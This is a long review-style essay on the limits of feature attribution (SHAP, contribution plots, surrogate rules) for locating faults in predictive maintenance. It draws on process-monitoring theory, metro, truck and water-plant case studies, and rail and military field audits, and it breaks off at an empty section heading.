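A healthy sensor can get a long bar in a feature importance chart because its readings normally agree with those of a faulty sensor. Chemical engineers encountered this problem in contribution plots long before SHAP existed. They monitor plants with principal component analysis, which compresses correlated readings into a few numbers and reconstructs the readings from them, much like a linear autoencoder. A contribution plot shows each sensor's squared reconstruction error.

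Suppose a model has learned that a group of sensors always agree. When their readings disagree, it reconstructs them as the closest set of readings that agree, with every sensor at the group's average. The table shows three cases in which the normal reading is 0.

| What happened | Readings | Rebuilt readings | Shares of the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two sensors is faulty | 4, 0 | 2, 2 | 50%, 50% |
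| First of three sensors is faulty | 3, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 67%, 17%, 17% |
| A fault affects two of three sensors | 3, 3, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 17%, 17%, 67% |

With two sensors, the chart cannot show which one is faulty. A third sensor helps because its reading can agree with the healthy one's, and with ten sensors a single faulty one would get 90% of the error. But if a fault moves two of three sensors, the one that has not moved gets the longest bar because it disagrees with the other two. Real machine faults often affect several sensors at once, so this case matters more in a workshop than a single broken sensor.

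*Generalized contribution plots in multivariate statistical process monitoring* (Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde, 2000) describes a model built from 45 normal batches of an industrial process, using two temperatures and a pressure that were closely correlated. In a simulated new batch, one temperature and the pressure jumped halfway through, while the other temperature stayed exactly on target. The model still showed large errors for the on-target temperature, an effect engineers call smearing.

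The errors also spread backwards in time, to the part of the batch before the jump. Westerhuis and colleagues could remove this spread by recalculating the errors at each moment, but the same method could not remove the spread across sensors. Contribution plots still seemed to them to work well in practice. They advised comparing each error with its usual size in normal batches, and showing operators the suspect reading next to its normal course.

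### The proposed cure and its limits

In 2008, Alcala and Qin, in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, proposed a different score. For each sensor in turn, the software calculates how far the total squared error would fall if it could replace that one reading with the best possible value. The result is

RBCᵢ = eᵢ² / cᵢᵢ

where eᵢ is the reconstruction error of sensor i, and cᵢᵢ is the part of a deviation on that sensor alone that remains as its own error after rebuilding. In the case with readings of 3, 0 and 0, cᵢᵢ is 2/3 and the errors are 2, −1 and −1, so the scores are 6, 1.5 and 1.5. Correcting the first sensor would remove the whole error of 6. The shares are still 67%, 17% and 17%, because the three sensors are interchangeable and the correction is the same for each.

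The new score makes a difference when sensors have unequal roles. Suppose three sensors' deviations from their normal values, a, b and c, always satisfy 2a + 2b + c = 0 when the sensors are healthy. A fault then raises c from 0 to 9 while a and b stay at 0. The closest healthy deviations are −2, −2 and 8, which leaves errors of 2, 2 and 1. The ordinary contribution plot therefore attributes only 11% of the squared error to the faulty sensor and 44% to each healthy one.

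Alcala and Qin proved that no healthy sensor can get a higher score than the faulty one under their method, provided all the healthy sensors are exactly normal. But healthy sensors can tie with the faulty one, and then the scores don't identify which sensor is faulty. In the example just given, all three scores are 9, because correcting any one of the readings would restore the balance. With two sensors that should agree, both scores are 8.

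In their simulation of 2,000 faults, each on one of six sensors, the new score did better on average than the ordinary plot. Among the faults that the reconstruction error detected, the plot identified the right sensor 78.3% of the time and the score 90.9%. Combining the reconstruction error with a second measure of abnormality raised these figures to 95.3% and 97.9%.

These figures are for single broken sensors. In *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* (2013), Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues tested two simultaneous sensor faults. Ordinary contributions based on the reconstruction error were right at most 7% of the time. The reconstruction-based score did better, but not as well as simply picking the sensors farthest from their normal values. This score smears faults onto healthy sensors too, because the software compares each healthy sensor with others that include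 the faulty ones.

Van den Kerkhof and colleagues advise engineers to use all the sensors together to detect a fault but the individual readings to locate it, unless the model's internal summaries have a clear physical meaning. Looking for the readings farthest from normal had an advantage in their simulation, where healthy readings stayed near a fixed average. On a machine whose load varies, those readings may only reflect a heavy load.

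Autoencoders can also spread error from faulty readings to healthy ones, because both pass through the same compressed summary. Their nonlinearity makes it harder to predict how much error each reading receives, but there is no general reason to expect the spreading to disappear.

### Correlated sensors and Shapley values

Shapley values do not reliably identify the faulty sensor either. *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (Blum, Fang and Freytag, 2025) compares two ways to test whether a sensor is anomalous, one using its Shapley value and the other using only how unusual its own reading is. The paper proves that the two tests are identical for independent sensors, so calculating the Shapley value gains nothing. In some cases with two correlated sensors, the Shapley test flagged the healthy sensor with a probability that approached one as the fault on the other sensor grew.

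Their formula shows why. Suppose both sensors vary equally in normal operation and have a correlation of ρ. If one develops a large fault while the other reads exactly its average, the healthy sensor's share of the total approaches ρ²/2, or about 40% for a correlation of 0.9. The healthy sensor's score grows with the fault and eventually passes any fixed threshold. This is worse for software that flags sensors automatically than for a technician who looks at a ranking, because the faulty sensor still has the longer bar. But at 60% to 40%, the technician would probably have to check both.

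A follow-up paper, *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization* (Fang and Blum, 2026), repeated the comparison with the best possible classifiers, built from the exact distributions of healthy and anomalous readings. The tests were again identical for independent sensors. For two very strongly correlated sensors with a constant error added to one, the Shapley test was better when the correlation was positive and worse when it was negative. Combining the two tests worked better than using either one alone. Real classifiers are less accurate than these, and machines have many more than two sensors, so neither paper establishes how often SHAP fails in practice.

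Correlation also makes a ranking depend on which of several equally good models the engineers trained. If two thermometers sit on the same bearing, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and another a model that relies on the second. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that in such cases no ranking can reflect the model, stay the same after retraining, and put every input in order all at once. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way.

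They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 separately trained models and reporting inputs as tied when their importance cannot be separated. A tie is sensible for the two thermometers because both point to the same bearing. But the average describes a family of models rather than the one that raised the alarm. The theorem also concerns the overall importance of inputs, which is more relevant to an engineer reviewing a model than to a technician with one alarm.

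Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit on what people can infer from methods that are both complete and linear. Caraker and colleagues misread this as proof that no method can have both properties, but SHAP has both. Their own theorem limits how stable a feature ranking can be.

### Severity, deadline, cost and repair

Even a ranking that always put the right sensor first would leave out most of what a planner needs. In the example of three sensors that normally agree, the shares are 67%, 17% and 17% whether the fault is 3 or 30. A chart of absolute errors would have longer bars for the larger fault, but the bars would measure how unusual the readings are. Engineers need a physical model or records of similar faults to convert that measure into the length of a crack or the size of a leak.

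When the model forecasts remaining life, SHAP's bars are in days, so they can be misread as a schedule. In the pump example, vibration's value of −40 does not mean that fixing the vibration would add 40 days. The deadline comes from the 30-day forecast, which the planner already had.

The shares are not probabilities either, and choosing a repair requires them. Suppose the compressor's alarm is certainly real, and the sensor nearest the valve has 67% of the total. If the planner reads this as a 67% chance of a valve fault, replacing only the valve has an expected cost of 2,000 + 0.33 × 20,000 = 8,600, so replacing both parts for 7,000 seems better. But if past repairs show that the valve was at fault in 95% of cases with this pattern, replacing only the valve costs 3,000 on average and is the better choice. The planner needs the record of past repairs, which the chart does not contain.

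Models usually don't take costs, spare parts or possible repairs as inputs, so an attribution cannot include them. Bobek and colleagues write that wind-farm planners need to know how severe and complex a problem is, and that popular methods such as SHAP and LIME are not sufficient for this. Counterfactual explanations at least describe changes, but these are changes in sensor readings rather than repairs, and some may be physically impossible.

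For judging severity and planning repairs, these gaps support Pashami and colleagues' claim that feature importance meets none of the needs. The claim is too strong for locating a fault, because a ranking of features can help when a sensor sits near the cause and the fault does not affect many other readings.

### What attribution is good for

It is a little unfair to criticize feature importance for not telling operators what maintenance to do. According to Pashami and colleagues, most research on explainable AI aims either to increase users' trust or to help developers find and correct errors in a model. Developers looking for those errors benefit from an explanation that describes the model rather than the machine.

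If most of the failures in the training data happened in summer, a model may learn to give alarms on hot days. Its accuracy can look excellent on test data from the same period, but an engineer who saw ambient temperature at the top of a SHAP chart would be suspicious. The dairy-processing chart showed a similar problem, because the most important input was the one used to define the label. A developer who sees this can change the label or remove the input before the model reaches a workshop.

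The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies here too, because SHAP came close to guessing on the task of determining whether a model's output is sensitive to a given input near a given case. But an auditor can start with the easier question of whether the model uses ambient temperature at all. If the model ignores an input completely, the input's exact Shapley value is zero, provided the software fills in missing readings independently of the others. A value clearly different from zero therefore shows that the model uses the input somewhere. A value of zero in one case does not prove that the model ignores the input, since positive and negative effects can cancel out. The engineer can follow up by varying the ambient temperature in the input or retraining the model without it.

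Attribution can also expose a broken sensor. If one thermometer has a large contribution while several others on the same bearing read normally, that thermometer is probably faulty. The reconstruction-based score did best in this situation, with one faulty sensor and all the others healthy. Here the sensor with the longest bar is also the part that needs replacing.

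## Tests on recorded machine data

Most repairs are to valves, pipes, motors and other parts that are not sensors. Researchers can test explanations of such faults on recorded data by comparing the part an explanation points to with the part named in the workshop's records.

### Rules for alarms on the Porto metro

Gama and colleagues tried this with the compressed-air unit of one Porto metro train, which has no spare unit. The data contained eight analogue and eight digital signals for every second from January to June 2022. The autoencoder processed one compressor cycle at a time (one filling of the air tanks and the use of that air). Its alarm threshold, Q₃ + 3 × IQR, was 2.57.

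Alongside it, a second program learned rules that predict the autoencoder's error from the same inputs. The rules are a surrogate model, a simple model trained to imitate a black box so that people can read it. One of them reads:

If B1_H1 > 1.5, then the reconstruction error is 1.52.

H1 is a valve that responds to pressure above 10.2 bar, and B1 is the first part of the filling phase. The rule therefore describes an unusual reading at this valve while the compressor is running to fill the tanks.

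High errors are rare, so a program that learns from every cycle equally will mostly learn about normal operation. Gama and colleagues corrected for this by oversampling, showing each cycle to the program K times, where K is the distance of its error from the average, in standard deviations, rounded up. A cycle whose error was 3.2 standard deviations from the average was shown four times.

They report that the rules correctly identified the cause of the alarm in all three failures they studied. In their account, a rule lists the sensors, and a table of sensors then shows which component has the problem. *The MetroPT dataset for predictive maintenance* (Veloso, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the maintenance records for the same failures, so we can repeat the look-up.

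| Fault in the maintenance record | Sensors in the rule | Where the table puts them | Actual error | Error predicted by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst pipe to the brakes, suspension and other users of air, 28 February | Compressor pressure, oil temperature | Compressor | 3.83 | 1.63 |
| Faulty pilot valve in the air dryer, 23 March | H1 valve | Air control panel | 2.82 | 1.52 |
| Oil leak in the compressor, 30 May | Oil temperature, compressor pressure | Compressor | 2.74 | 1.61 |

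The look-up leads to the right component only for the oil leak. For the burst pipe, it leads to the compressor, which was probably working harder to make up for the escaping air. Gama and colleagues explain the oil temperature in the rule this way. The rules for the burst pipe and the oil leak also involve the same two sensors, with different thresholds and parts of the cycle, so a technician could not distinguish the two faults by sensor names alone.

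The H1 rule is harder to judge. The paper's sensor table places H1 in the air control panel, its text places H1 in the compressor, and the maintenance record places the fault in the air dryer. But the record describes a pilot valve that opened the drain pipes while the compressor was running, which fits the rule well. An engineer who knew the air system might have found the valve from the rule. Gama and colleagues had the maintenance reports when they interpreted the rules, so their success does not show that someone without the reports would have found the fault.

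The alarms themselves were useful. The burst-pipe alarm came more than six hours before the recorded start of the failure, and the pilot-valve alarm came about 27 hours before. The oil-leak alarm came 17 minutes after the recorded start, but the driver had no other warning, and the compressor's motor eventually seized. Even a vague instruction to check the compressor could have prevented that.

Gama and colleagues also say that a rule's output indicates how severe the failure is. The three predictions are almost equal, although the pilot valve returned to normal the same afternoon and the oil leak destroyed a motor. The autoencoder's error was lowest for the oil leak, so it would also have been a poor guide to severity.

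For the pilot valve, Gama and colleagues compare the rule with a SHAP chart. The chart lists positive and negative contributions from several features, while the rule has one condition, and they argue that fewer conditions are easier to interpret. That is plausible, but the comparison covers a single failure, and they did not measure whether either explanation would change a technician's decision. They did ask the metro's engineering and maintenance teams to check the alarms against the reports. The teams agreed that the model had helped them understand behaviour that the manufacturer had not described.

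### How well the rules imitate the autoencoder

A surrogate explains a black box only to the extent that it behaves like the black box, a property known as fidelity. In all three failures, the rules predicted an error well below the alarm threshold of 2.57, so they would not have triggered the alarm.

Each rule predicts the average error of the cycles it has covered. The H1 rule's low average of 1.52 means that its condition must also have held in cycles with errors below the alarm level. The condition may therefore be part of the reason for the alarm, but it cannot be all of it.

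Oversampling did not make the predictions more accurate. The error over all cycles rose slightly, from 0.960 to 0.964. The error on only the cycles with high reconstruction errors, which oversampling should have reduced, rose from 3.087 to 3.099, both larger than the alarm threshold.

Oversampling changed which rules the program learned. The program learned four rules without it, none of which predicted an error above the threshold, and six with it, two of which did. Gama and colleagues report that the program captured none of the failures without oversampling, but neither of the high-error rules is among those they show for the three failures.

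### Simpler rules for the same fleet

Two of the same researchers later criticized these rules as too complicated. In *Interpretable Rules for Online Failure Prediction*, Jakobs, Veloso and Gama (2025) used another Porto recording, from April to July 2022, with one air leak and one oil leak. Their autoencoder detected both leaks more than two hours before the train's own low-pressure warning, with no false alarms. They then trained small decision trees to separate the alarm periods from normal operation, using the average, variance, minimum and maximum of each signal over a half-hour period.

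Each resulting rule is a single threshold on maximum airflow, above 16.05 m³/h for an air leak and above 16.18 m³/h for an oil leak. The rules are easy to read, but they do not distinguish the two faults.

The flowmeter is expensive and not every train has one, so Jakobs and colleagues also looked for rules without it. This time the rules for the two faults used different sensors. The rule for the air leak was an oil temperature above 72.16 °C, and the main condition for the oil leak was a compressor pressure above 10.61 bar. A technician who went by the sensor names would look for an oil problem in the train with the air leak, and vice versa.

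The rules separate alarms from normal operation, as the researchers trained them to do, but a technician already knows that something is wrong and needs to tell one fault from another. The thresholds also give little information about the machine. A single rule with a threshold of 9.58 m³/h covered both failures, and Jakobs and colleagues note that countless other values would fit equally well. They conclude that such rules cannot reliably show at what point parts of the unit break down.

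A model can learn to identify the type of fault if the training data include that type. *An explainable machine learning framework for railway predictive maintenance* did this with the January-to-June recording. Its best classifier distinguished between normal operation, oil leaks, air leaks in the dryer and air leaks in the "clients" (the parts that use the air) with 99.62% accuracy. The paper also turned the features its decision trees relied on most into sentences for the maintenance team.

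But its list of failures swaps the two air leaks. It assigns the February failure to the dryer and the March failure to the clients, while Veloso and colleagues describe a photograph of the burst pipe from February. Swapping two labels throughout does not affect a classifier's accuracy, so the mistake did not show in the score, and a fluent explanation would have named the wrong component. Each type of fault also occurred only once in the recording, so the classifier may have learned to recognize three particular incidents, which is much easier than recognizing a new leak on another train.

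### Scania trucks: 3,052 urgent warnings

Three failures are too few to estimate how often an explanation is right. Scania's public dataset is much larger. It covers 33,641 trucks and one engine component, called Component X to protect company secrets. In *SCANIA Component X dataset*, Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues (2024) sort the trucks into classes by the time left before the component fails. Class 0 means more than 48 time steps, and class 4, the most urgent, means six or fewer. They do not disclose how long a time step is.

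Scania's experts also set a cost for each kind of mistake. Sending a class 0 truck to the workshop for an unnecessary check costs 7 to 10 units, depending on how urgent the warning was. Missing a truck that will soon fail costs 200 to 500 units. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* reports a total cost of 37,733 on the 5,045 test trucks, the lowest among the published results it lists.

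Without any model, treating every truck as class 0 would cost 56,100, and treating every truck as class 4 would cost 49,671. The second figure is exactly the score listed for one of the earlier published models. The new model's total is 24% lower than the cost of checking every truck, but most of that total still comes from unnecessary checks.

| True class | Trucks | Placed in class 0 | Placed in classes 1–3 | Placed in class 4 |
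|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (more than 48 steps left) | 4,903 | 1,756 | 219 | 2,928 |
| 1–3 (6 to 48 steps left) | 82 | 6 | 3 | 73 |
| 4 (at most 6 steps left) | 60 | 8 | 1 | 51 |

The model caught 51 of the 60 most urgent trucks, but only by putting 3,052 trucks in the most urgent class. A workshop would have to check about 60 trucks to find one that was about to fail. The chance that a truck is about to fail is 1.2% before a warning and only 1.7% after one. According to the study, so many false alarms turn predictive maintenance back into a kind of preventive maintenance.

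A workshop with 3,052 warnings needs to know which trucks to check first. The study's explanation is a global SHAP chart, which is the same for every truck. Its top feature is time_step, the time the component has been in use, followed by features with names such as 397_31 and 459_19. Scania's engineers could decode the names, but the features summarize how the truck has been used. The model covers only one component, so the workshop already knows which component is faulty, and the chart does not show what is wrong with it. A list of trucks sorted by predicted chance of failure would be more helpful.

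The chart could be more useful to a developer. The study's charts for individual classes show that a long time in use pushed the model towards "healthy", while a short to medium time pushed it towards imminent failure. This is odd for a component that wears out, but the training data may explain it. The researchers kept only the last reading from each truck. If a component had failed, that reading came shortly before the repair. For the other trucks, it came at the end of the observation period, often after longer use. A long time in use could therefore have become a sign of a healthy truck.

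In the test data, Kharazian and colleagues cut off each truck's record at a random point, so healthy trucks can also have short times in use. The model may have mistaken many of them for trucks about to fail. It placed 14% of the class 0 trucks in class 4 on the training data and 60% on the test data. Ordinary overfitting could also widen this gap, and retraining the model without time_step would help separate the two causes.

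### Scoring attributions against known causes

When researchers cause the faults themselves, they know the true causes and can count how often an attribution finds them. In *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested attributions this way on a recording from SWaT, a small but realistic water-treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators. The recording covers seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks on the plant. The researchers measured what share of the true causes appeared among the three or ten highest-ranked signals.

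| Method | Among the top 3 | Among the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order (calculated) | 0.059 | 0.196 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| ShaTS | 0.393 | 0.601 |
| Conditional attribution | 0.537 | 0.694 |

KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, did no better than a random order. The detector found the anomalies with an F1 score of 0.93, so poor detection does not explain this result. With four other detectors, some of them more accurate, KernelSHAP's top-three score stayed between 0.04 and 0.10.

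Mishra and colleagues attribute such failures to unrealistic comparisons. SHAP replaces a sensor reading with background values, which may not fit the readings from the other sensors. For example, the substitution may pair a running pump with zero flow, a combination absent from the normal operating data used to train the detector. The anomaly score then changes for reasons unrelated to the fault.

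Their own method looks for normal periods in which the other sensors had similar readings, and takes the replacement from there. The importance of sensor j is

φⱼ = (1/K) × Σ [ f(W) − f(W with sensor j replaced) ]

where W is the stretch of data that caused the alarm, f is the detector's anomaly score, and the sum runs over K similar normal periods. They used K = 3. If the score drops sharply when the flow takes a value that is normal for a running pump, the flow reading probably has something to do with the anomaly.

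ShaTS, the strongest of the older methods in this test, calculates one Shapley value for all of a sensor's readings over a period. It can also group sensors by plant section. *ShaTS* (2025) reports that the method found the right section of an industrial plant in 19 attacks, while ordinary SHAP with the values added up afterwards found it in 8. In one attack on a valve, neither method ranked the right valve first, but ShaTS gave 70.8% of the importance to the correct section, while SHAP gave it 39.4%. Sending a technician to the right section may be enough if the section is small.

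These results contradict the claim that attribution never helps to locate a fault. They also show that the most popular method can be useless for this while a related method works fairly well. The comparison may favor the new method, since its inventors ran it, and for their test on a working blast furnace they give heat maps and the approval of experts instead of a hit rate. Attacks are also easier to score than wear, because the signal the attacker manipulated is on the list of possible answers, while a worn bearing or a cracked pipe usually is not.

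Results were worse on a larger system. Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, recorded 171 signals from cloud storage servers while deliberately disconnecting disks, disrupting the network and stopping programs. They then ranked the signals by how much each contributed to the anomaly scores of three of the best detectors. The rankings were almost indistinguishable from random ones. They were worst for disk failures, which affected only 4 to 12 signals. The rankings looked best for a type of failure that affected 140 signals on average, but even a random ranking would mostly pick affected signals in that case.

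The disk failures are the closest match to the problem in a workshop, where a technician must find a few faulty items among many healthy ones. However, servers are not machines with moving parts, and the researchers tested the detectors' built-in scores, which are simpler than SHAP or conditional attribution.

They also asked five large language models to interpret the recordings. The models correctly named an affected signal in about 1–2% of cases. Telling them which components were affected slightly improved their guesses about the type of failure but made almost no difference to their judgments of its severity. Each model had to answer in a single call, with no training on the system, so an AI agent that could query the data might do much better.

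### Symptoms, causes and a standard of comparison

Attribution may fail because the most abnormal signal is only a symptom. *Knowledge-Graph-Guided Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Explainable Root Cause Analysis in Automotive HiL Validation* (2026) reviews industrial fault diagnosis and finds that attribution methods frequently confuse symptoms with causes. It cites a study of the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant in which the variables that deviated most were often symptoms. Attribution matched the cause of the cooling-water fault described earlier, but that was only one fault in the same plant.

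Some methods try to separate the two by assuming that a fault directly disturbs only a few signals. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) uses one called ARCANA, which searches for a small correction to the readings that would let the autoencoder reproduce them accurately. ARCANA penalizes the total size of the correction, so most sensors get none, and it reports the three with the largest corrections as candidate causes. The assumption suits a single stuck valve but would not suit the storage failures that affected 140 signals.

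Vibration data offer a better standard for checking explanations, because engineers can often calculate the frequency a damaged bearing or gear should produce. That frequency is only useful for checking if the explanation is also expressed in frequencies. *CS-SHAP* (2025) tested several versions of SHAP on simulated faults with known frequencies. SHAP values for individual moments in the raw signal were of little use, since the impacts occurred at different times in each sample. Versions based on frequencies did much better, and the one proposed in the paper recovered both the frequency of the vibration and the rate at which it rose and fell.

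*A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) points out that an attribution map does not itself supply such a reference value. An expert usually has to judge whether the map is physically plausible. A technician without that expertise could not tell a good map from a bad one.

Engineers also have older measures of whether a sensor is suitable for forecasting. They check whether its readings move steadily in one direction, how closely they follow time, and whether different machines reach similar values at failure. On simulated aircraft engines, a score combining these measures had a rank correlation of 0.68 with SHAP importance, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The main disagreement concerned the bypass ratio, which compares the air flowing around the engine's core with the air flowing through it. SHAP ranked it first, although its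 values at failure varied widely between engines. The partial agreement gives developers some reassurance that the model relies on sensible signals, but it does not help locate a fault, because both rankings measure how well a sensor tracks ageing, whichever part is ageing.

### When the repair record is wrong

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually take the cause of a failure from workshop records. In the Scania data, Kharazian and colleagues count a component as failed if a workshop replaced it or marked it as repaired. This rule is reasonable for a large fleet, but it also counts healthy components as failed if a workshop replaced them by mistake.

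The train whose workshop replaced the wrong part shows how this could distort a test. The record of the first visit would name the replaced part, so the test would count an explanation as right if it repeated the workshop's mistake and wrong if it identified the faulty part. The error would stay in the record unless someone linked that visit to the train's return a few hours later and corrected the entry.

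Even a perfect record contains only the repair that the workshop chose with the information it had. Researchers can run a new model on the recorded sensor data, but they cannot tell from the record what the technician would have decided after seeing a different explanation.

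## Field studies: what happens to warnings inside maintenance organisations

Researchers have watched or questioned staff in British railway control rooms to find out what people do after a warning, and auditors have done the same in the US armed forces. In both places, the response depended partly on how well people understood the warning, but also on whether they believed it, had the part in stock and had time to fit it.

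### Planning a repair at sea

A wind-turbine repair like the one Pashami and colleagues describe requires decisions from several people. In a hypothetical case, a model warns that a gearbox bearing in an offshore turbine is wearing out. An engineer on shore decides whether the warning is real. The engineer and the technicians then decide which part to replace, and that determines which vessel they need. Technicians can take a new sensor out on a small crew boat, but a gearbox needs a vessel with a crane. If they misjudge the part, they may hire the wrong vessel.

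Suppose the bearing takes six weeks to arrive, the crane vessel is free from week 8, and the job needs three calm days in a row. In autumn, 40% of weeks include three such days, independently of each other. The chance that the repair is finished is then 40% by the end of week 8, 78% by the end of week 10 and 92% by the end of week 12. In summer, when 80% of weeks are calm enough, the chance is 96% by the end of week 9.

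A planner who wants at least a 90% chance of finishing in time therefore needs twelve weeks' notice in autumn but only nine in summer. A forecast of failure in ten weeks would leave enough time in July but not in October. The site manager could run the turbine at reduced power to slow the wear, but would need to know how much time that would gain.

| Decision | Who makes it in this example | What the model would have to supply |
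|---|---|---|
| Is the warning real? | Engineer on shore | The unusual readings, next to those of similar turbines |
| Which part, and so which vessel? | Engineer and technicians | The likely components, with probabilities |
| Can the turbine keep running? | Site manager | The severity, and how fast the damage grows at each power level |
| When should the ship sail? | Planner, with the vessel's crew | The chance of failure in each coming week |

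A train can usually reach the workshop by itself, so the timetable matters more than the weather. If an operator owns 50 trains, needs 46 for the morning peak and has three in the workshop for planned work, the control room can withdraw only one more without cancelling a service.

If two warnings arrive at 5 a.m., the controller needs to know which train is more likely to break down before the peak ends, and how much disruption that would cause. One train might be able to run a short route that passes the depot every two hours. The workshop planner then decides which planned job to postpone, and the technician needs to know which part is faulty early enough for the stores to have a replacement ready.

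### In the railway control room

In *Modelling decision-making within rail maintenance control rooms* (2020), Dadashi, Golightly and Sharples studied maintenance decisions in three British control centres that look after signals, track and other equipment. They observed each centre for four hours, then interviewed two experienced maintenance technicians at each. The interviews covered 24 recent difficult faults in total.

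The technicians first had to notice a fault, then check that it was genuine, diagnose it and choose a response. In one case, a signaller in the same room reported losing contact with a set of points, the movable rails that guide a train from one track to another. The technician concluded that the fault was genuine because manual control did not work either. The technician then checked the voltage and current, the weather and earlier faults at the same place, and had some idea of what was wrong before sending out a repair team. In their notes on the case, the researchers asked whether the repair team ever learned of this idea, and a model's diagnosis could also fail to reach the team.

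The cases that technicians most often chose as difficult included false alarms and failed points and signals. A technician who believes a false alarm may slow or stop trains and send people onto the track unnecessarily, and the delay can lead to fines. In five of the 24 cases, the technician was unsure whether the alarm was genuine and tested it. At least two of these alarms were false. The technicians had picked hard cases, so these numbers do not give a general rate of false alarms.

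At two of the centres, technicians judged whether an alarm was genuine from their own knowledge of the place and the equipment's history. Technicians at the third trusted the system more. Dadashi and colleagues suggest this was because staff there maintained the monitoring equipment more regularly and had recently updated the alarm thresholds. The reason is uncertain, because that centre also had more monitoring systems and only two of its technicians took part. But maintaining sensors well may be a simpler way to increase technicians' trust than providing explanations.

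*Alarm handling for health monitoring* (Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues, 2016), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, timed responses to alarms in a London control room that manages the power supply to railway lines. The study recorded 22 alarms in 18 hours, over two day shifts and two night shifts. Operators had expected half of them, because maintenance work or testing had set them off, and often dealt with these by telephone. This habit carries a risk, as operators recalled unexpected alarms that people had attributed to engineering work in the same area.

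The operators judged that six of the 11 unexpected alarms came with too much information and five with too little. Alarms with too much took twice as long to handle as those with too little. The extra information may have slowed the operators down, or they may have found it excessive because the fault was hard to diagnose. Eleven alarms are too few to tell which. The result is still a reason to be cautious about adding a chart to every alarm, since these operators were usually busy with something else when an alarm arrived.

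They planned a response by considering earlier faults at the location, recent engineering work, whether it was peak time and which maintenance team was closest. A model that uses only sensor data has none of this information.

Better explanations cannot help when a monitoring system sends no warning. According to The Construction Index's *Rail sector issued with landslip monitor alert* (2025), a landslip in the Lake District on 3 November 2025 exposed a weakness in slope monitoring. RAIB's *Urgent Safety Advice 01/2025* (2025), from Britain's rail accident investigators, puts the landslip at around 04:30, and a passenger train derailed there at about 06:10. Sensors had registered earlier movement, but it stayed below the threshold for a "green" alert. The debris then tipped two sensors over and buried them, apparently too quickly for them to send an alert, and blocked their wireless signal.

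### When a warning counts as an alarm

Control-room engineers have dealt with poor alarms for decades. The London study cites poor alarm handling as a contributing factor in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the Texaco refinery explosion of 1994. ISA-18.2, an American standard for alarms in the process industries, defines an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator. Under this definition, an accurate signal that requires no response is not an alarm.

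Many warnings from predictive models do not meet this definition but may still be useful to someone other than the operator. The table gives three invented examples.

| Warning | Response it requires | Where to send it |
|---|---|---|
| Readings are unusual, cause unknown | An engineer looks at them when time allows | The engineer's review list |
| Bearing likely to fail in about twelve weeks | Someone orders the part and books a vessel this week | The planner's list of jobs |
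| Brake air pressure likely to be too low within two hours | The operator takes the train out of service | The control-room alarm display |

On its own, an autoencoder's alarm belongs in the first row. Designers could move it to the third row by writing down a response for each type of warning, without having to explain the model. This requires either one response that is safe for every fault, such as stopping the machine, or a model that can distinguish faults that need different responses.

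The number of false warnings also matters. A written response would make the 3,052 urgent warnings in the Scania test look more like proper alarms, but nearly all would still be false, and the workshop could not keep up.

### Disbelief in the US military

The US Defense Department first told its services to adopt predictive maintenance in 2002. Between November 2021 and December 2022, GAO investigated the results by reviewing documents, questioning officials and visiting units, including an army aviation brigade, a bomber wing and a wing of refuelling aircraft. The DoD Inspector General's auditors had planned to check whether predictive maintenance met its goals for cost and availability, but they changed the question after finding that no weapon system had fully adopted it (*Audit of the Department of Defense's Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies*, 2022). Full adoption would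 have meant that crews regularly replaced parts because of forecasts, and not only in tests and pilot projects.

Both audits rely heavily on what officials said. They describe several distinct obstacles, but neither counts the warnings crews ignored or breaks them down by reason, so the share of inaction due to black-box models is unknown.

The most detailed account of ignored warnings comes from the USS *Mason*, a destroyer on which the Navy began a pilot project in 2020. In the first demonstration, the crew did not act on the warnings. Officials said the crew were sceptical because of several problems, including incorrect algorithms. For the second demonstration, the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who then acted on the warnings more often.

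GAO gives no rates, and the Navy made both changes together, so it is unclear how much the coaching contributed. The crew's scepticism seems to have been at least partly justified. A persuasive explanation of the first set of warnings could have led them to do unnecessary work.

Some of the reluctance came from a lack of understanding. An Air Force official told the DoD Inspector General that maintainers were not always comfortable replacing a working part because of computer data alone. Other Air Force officials wanted maintainers to know the reasons behind the thresholds for removing a part. Officials from all four services told GAO that staff also hesitated to change preventive maintenance intervals without understanding why.

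A ranking of sensors for one warning would not give maintainers these reasons. To trust a threshold, they need evidence that parts beyond it fail soon, such as how many of the last hundred parts removed at that threshold were found to be damaged.

Evidence of whether a forecast was right is hard to collect. When a workshop tests a removed part and it works, engineers record "no fault found". That can mean the forecast was wrong, or that the crew removed the part before the damage affected its operation, as intended. In 2022 the military had no common supply code for parts removed because of a forecast, so depots could not easily tell that these parts might soon fail. A depot might return one to stock, and it could then fail in the next aircraft. The military planned to introduce a code and a new tag by December 2022.

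The tag is a simple kind of explanation for the depot rather than the operator. The Air Force counted the parts it removed because of forecasts, but neither audit reports how many of those parts were sound.

Experienced staff may also distrust a system because it disagrees with them. Fikret's *Explainable AI for the Process Industry* describes a pulp and paper mill where few operators adopted a system that recommended how to use bleaching chemicals. The operators found it hard to trust advice that did not always match what they would have done. This is weak evidence about maintenance because it comes from a designer's portfolio page, concerns process control and includes no usage figures.

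### Missing parts, staff and records

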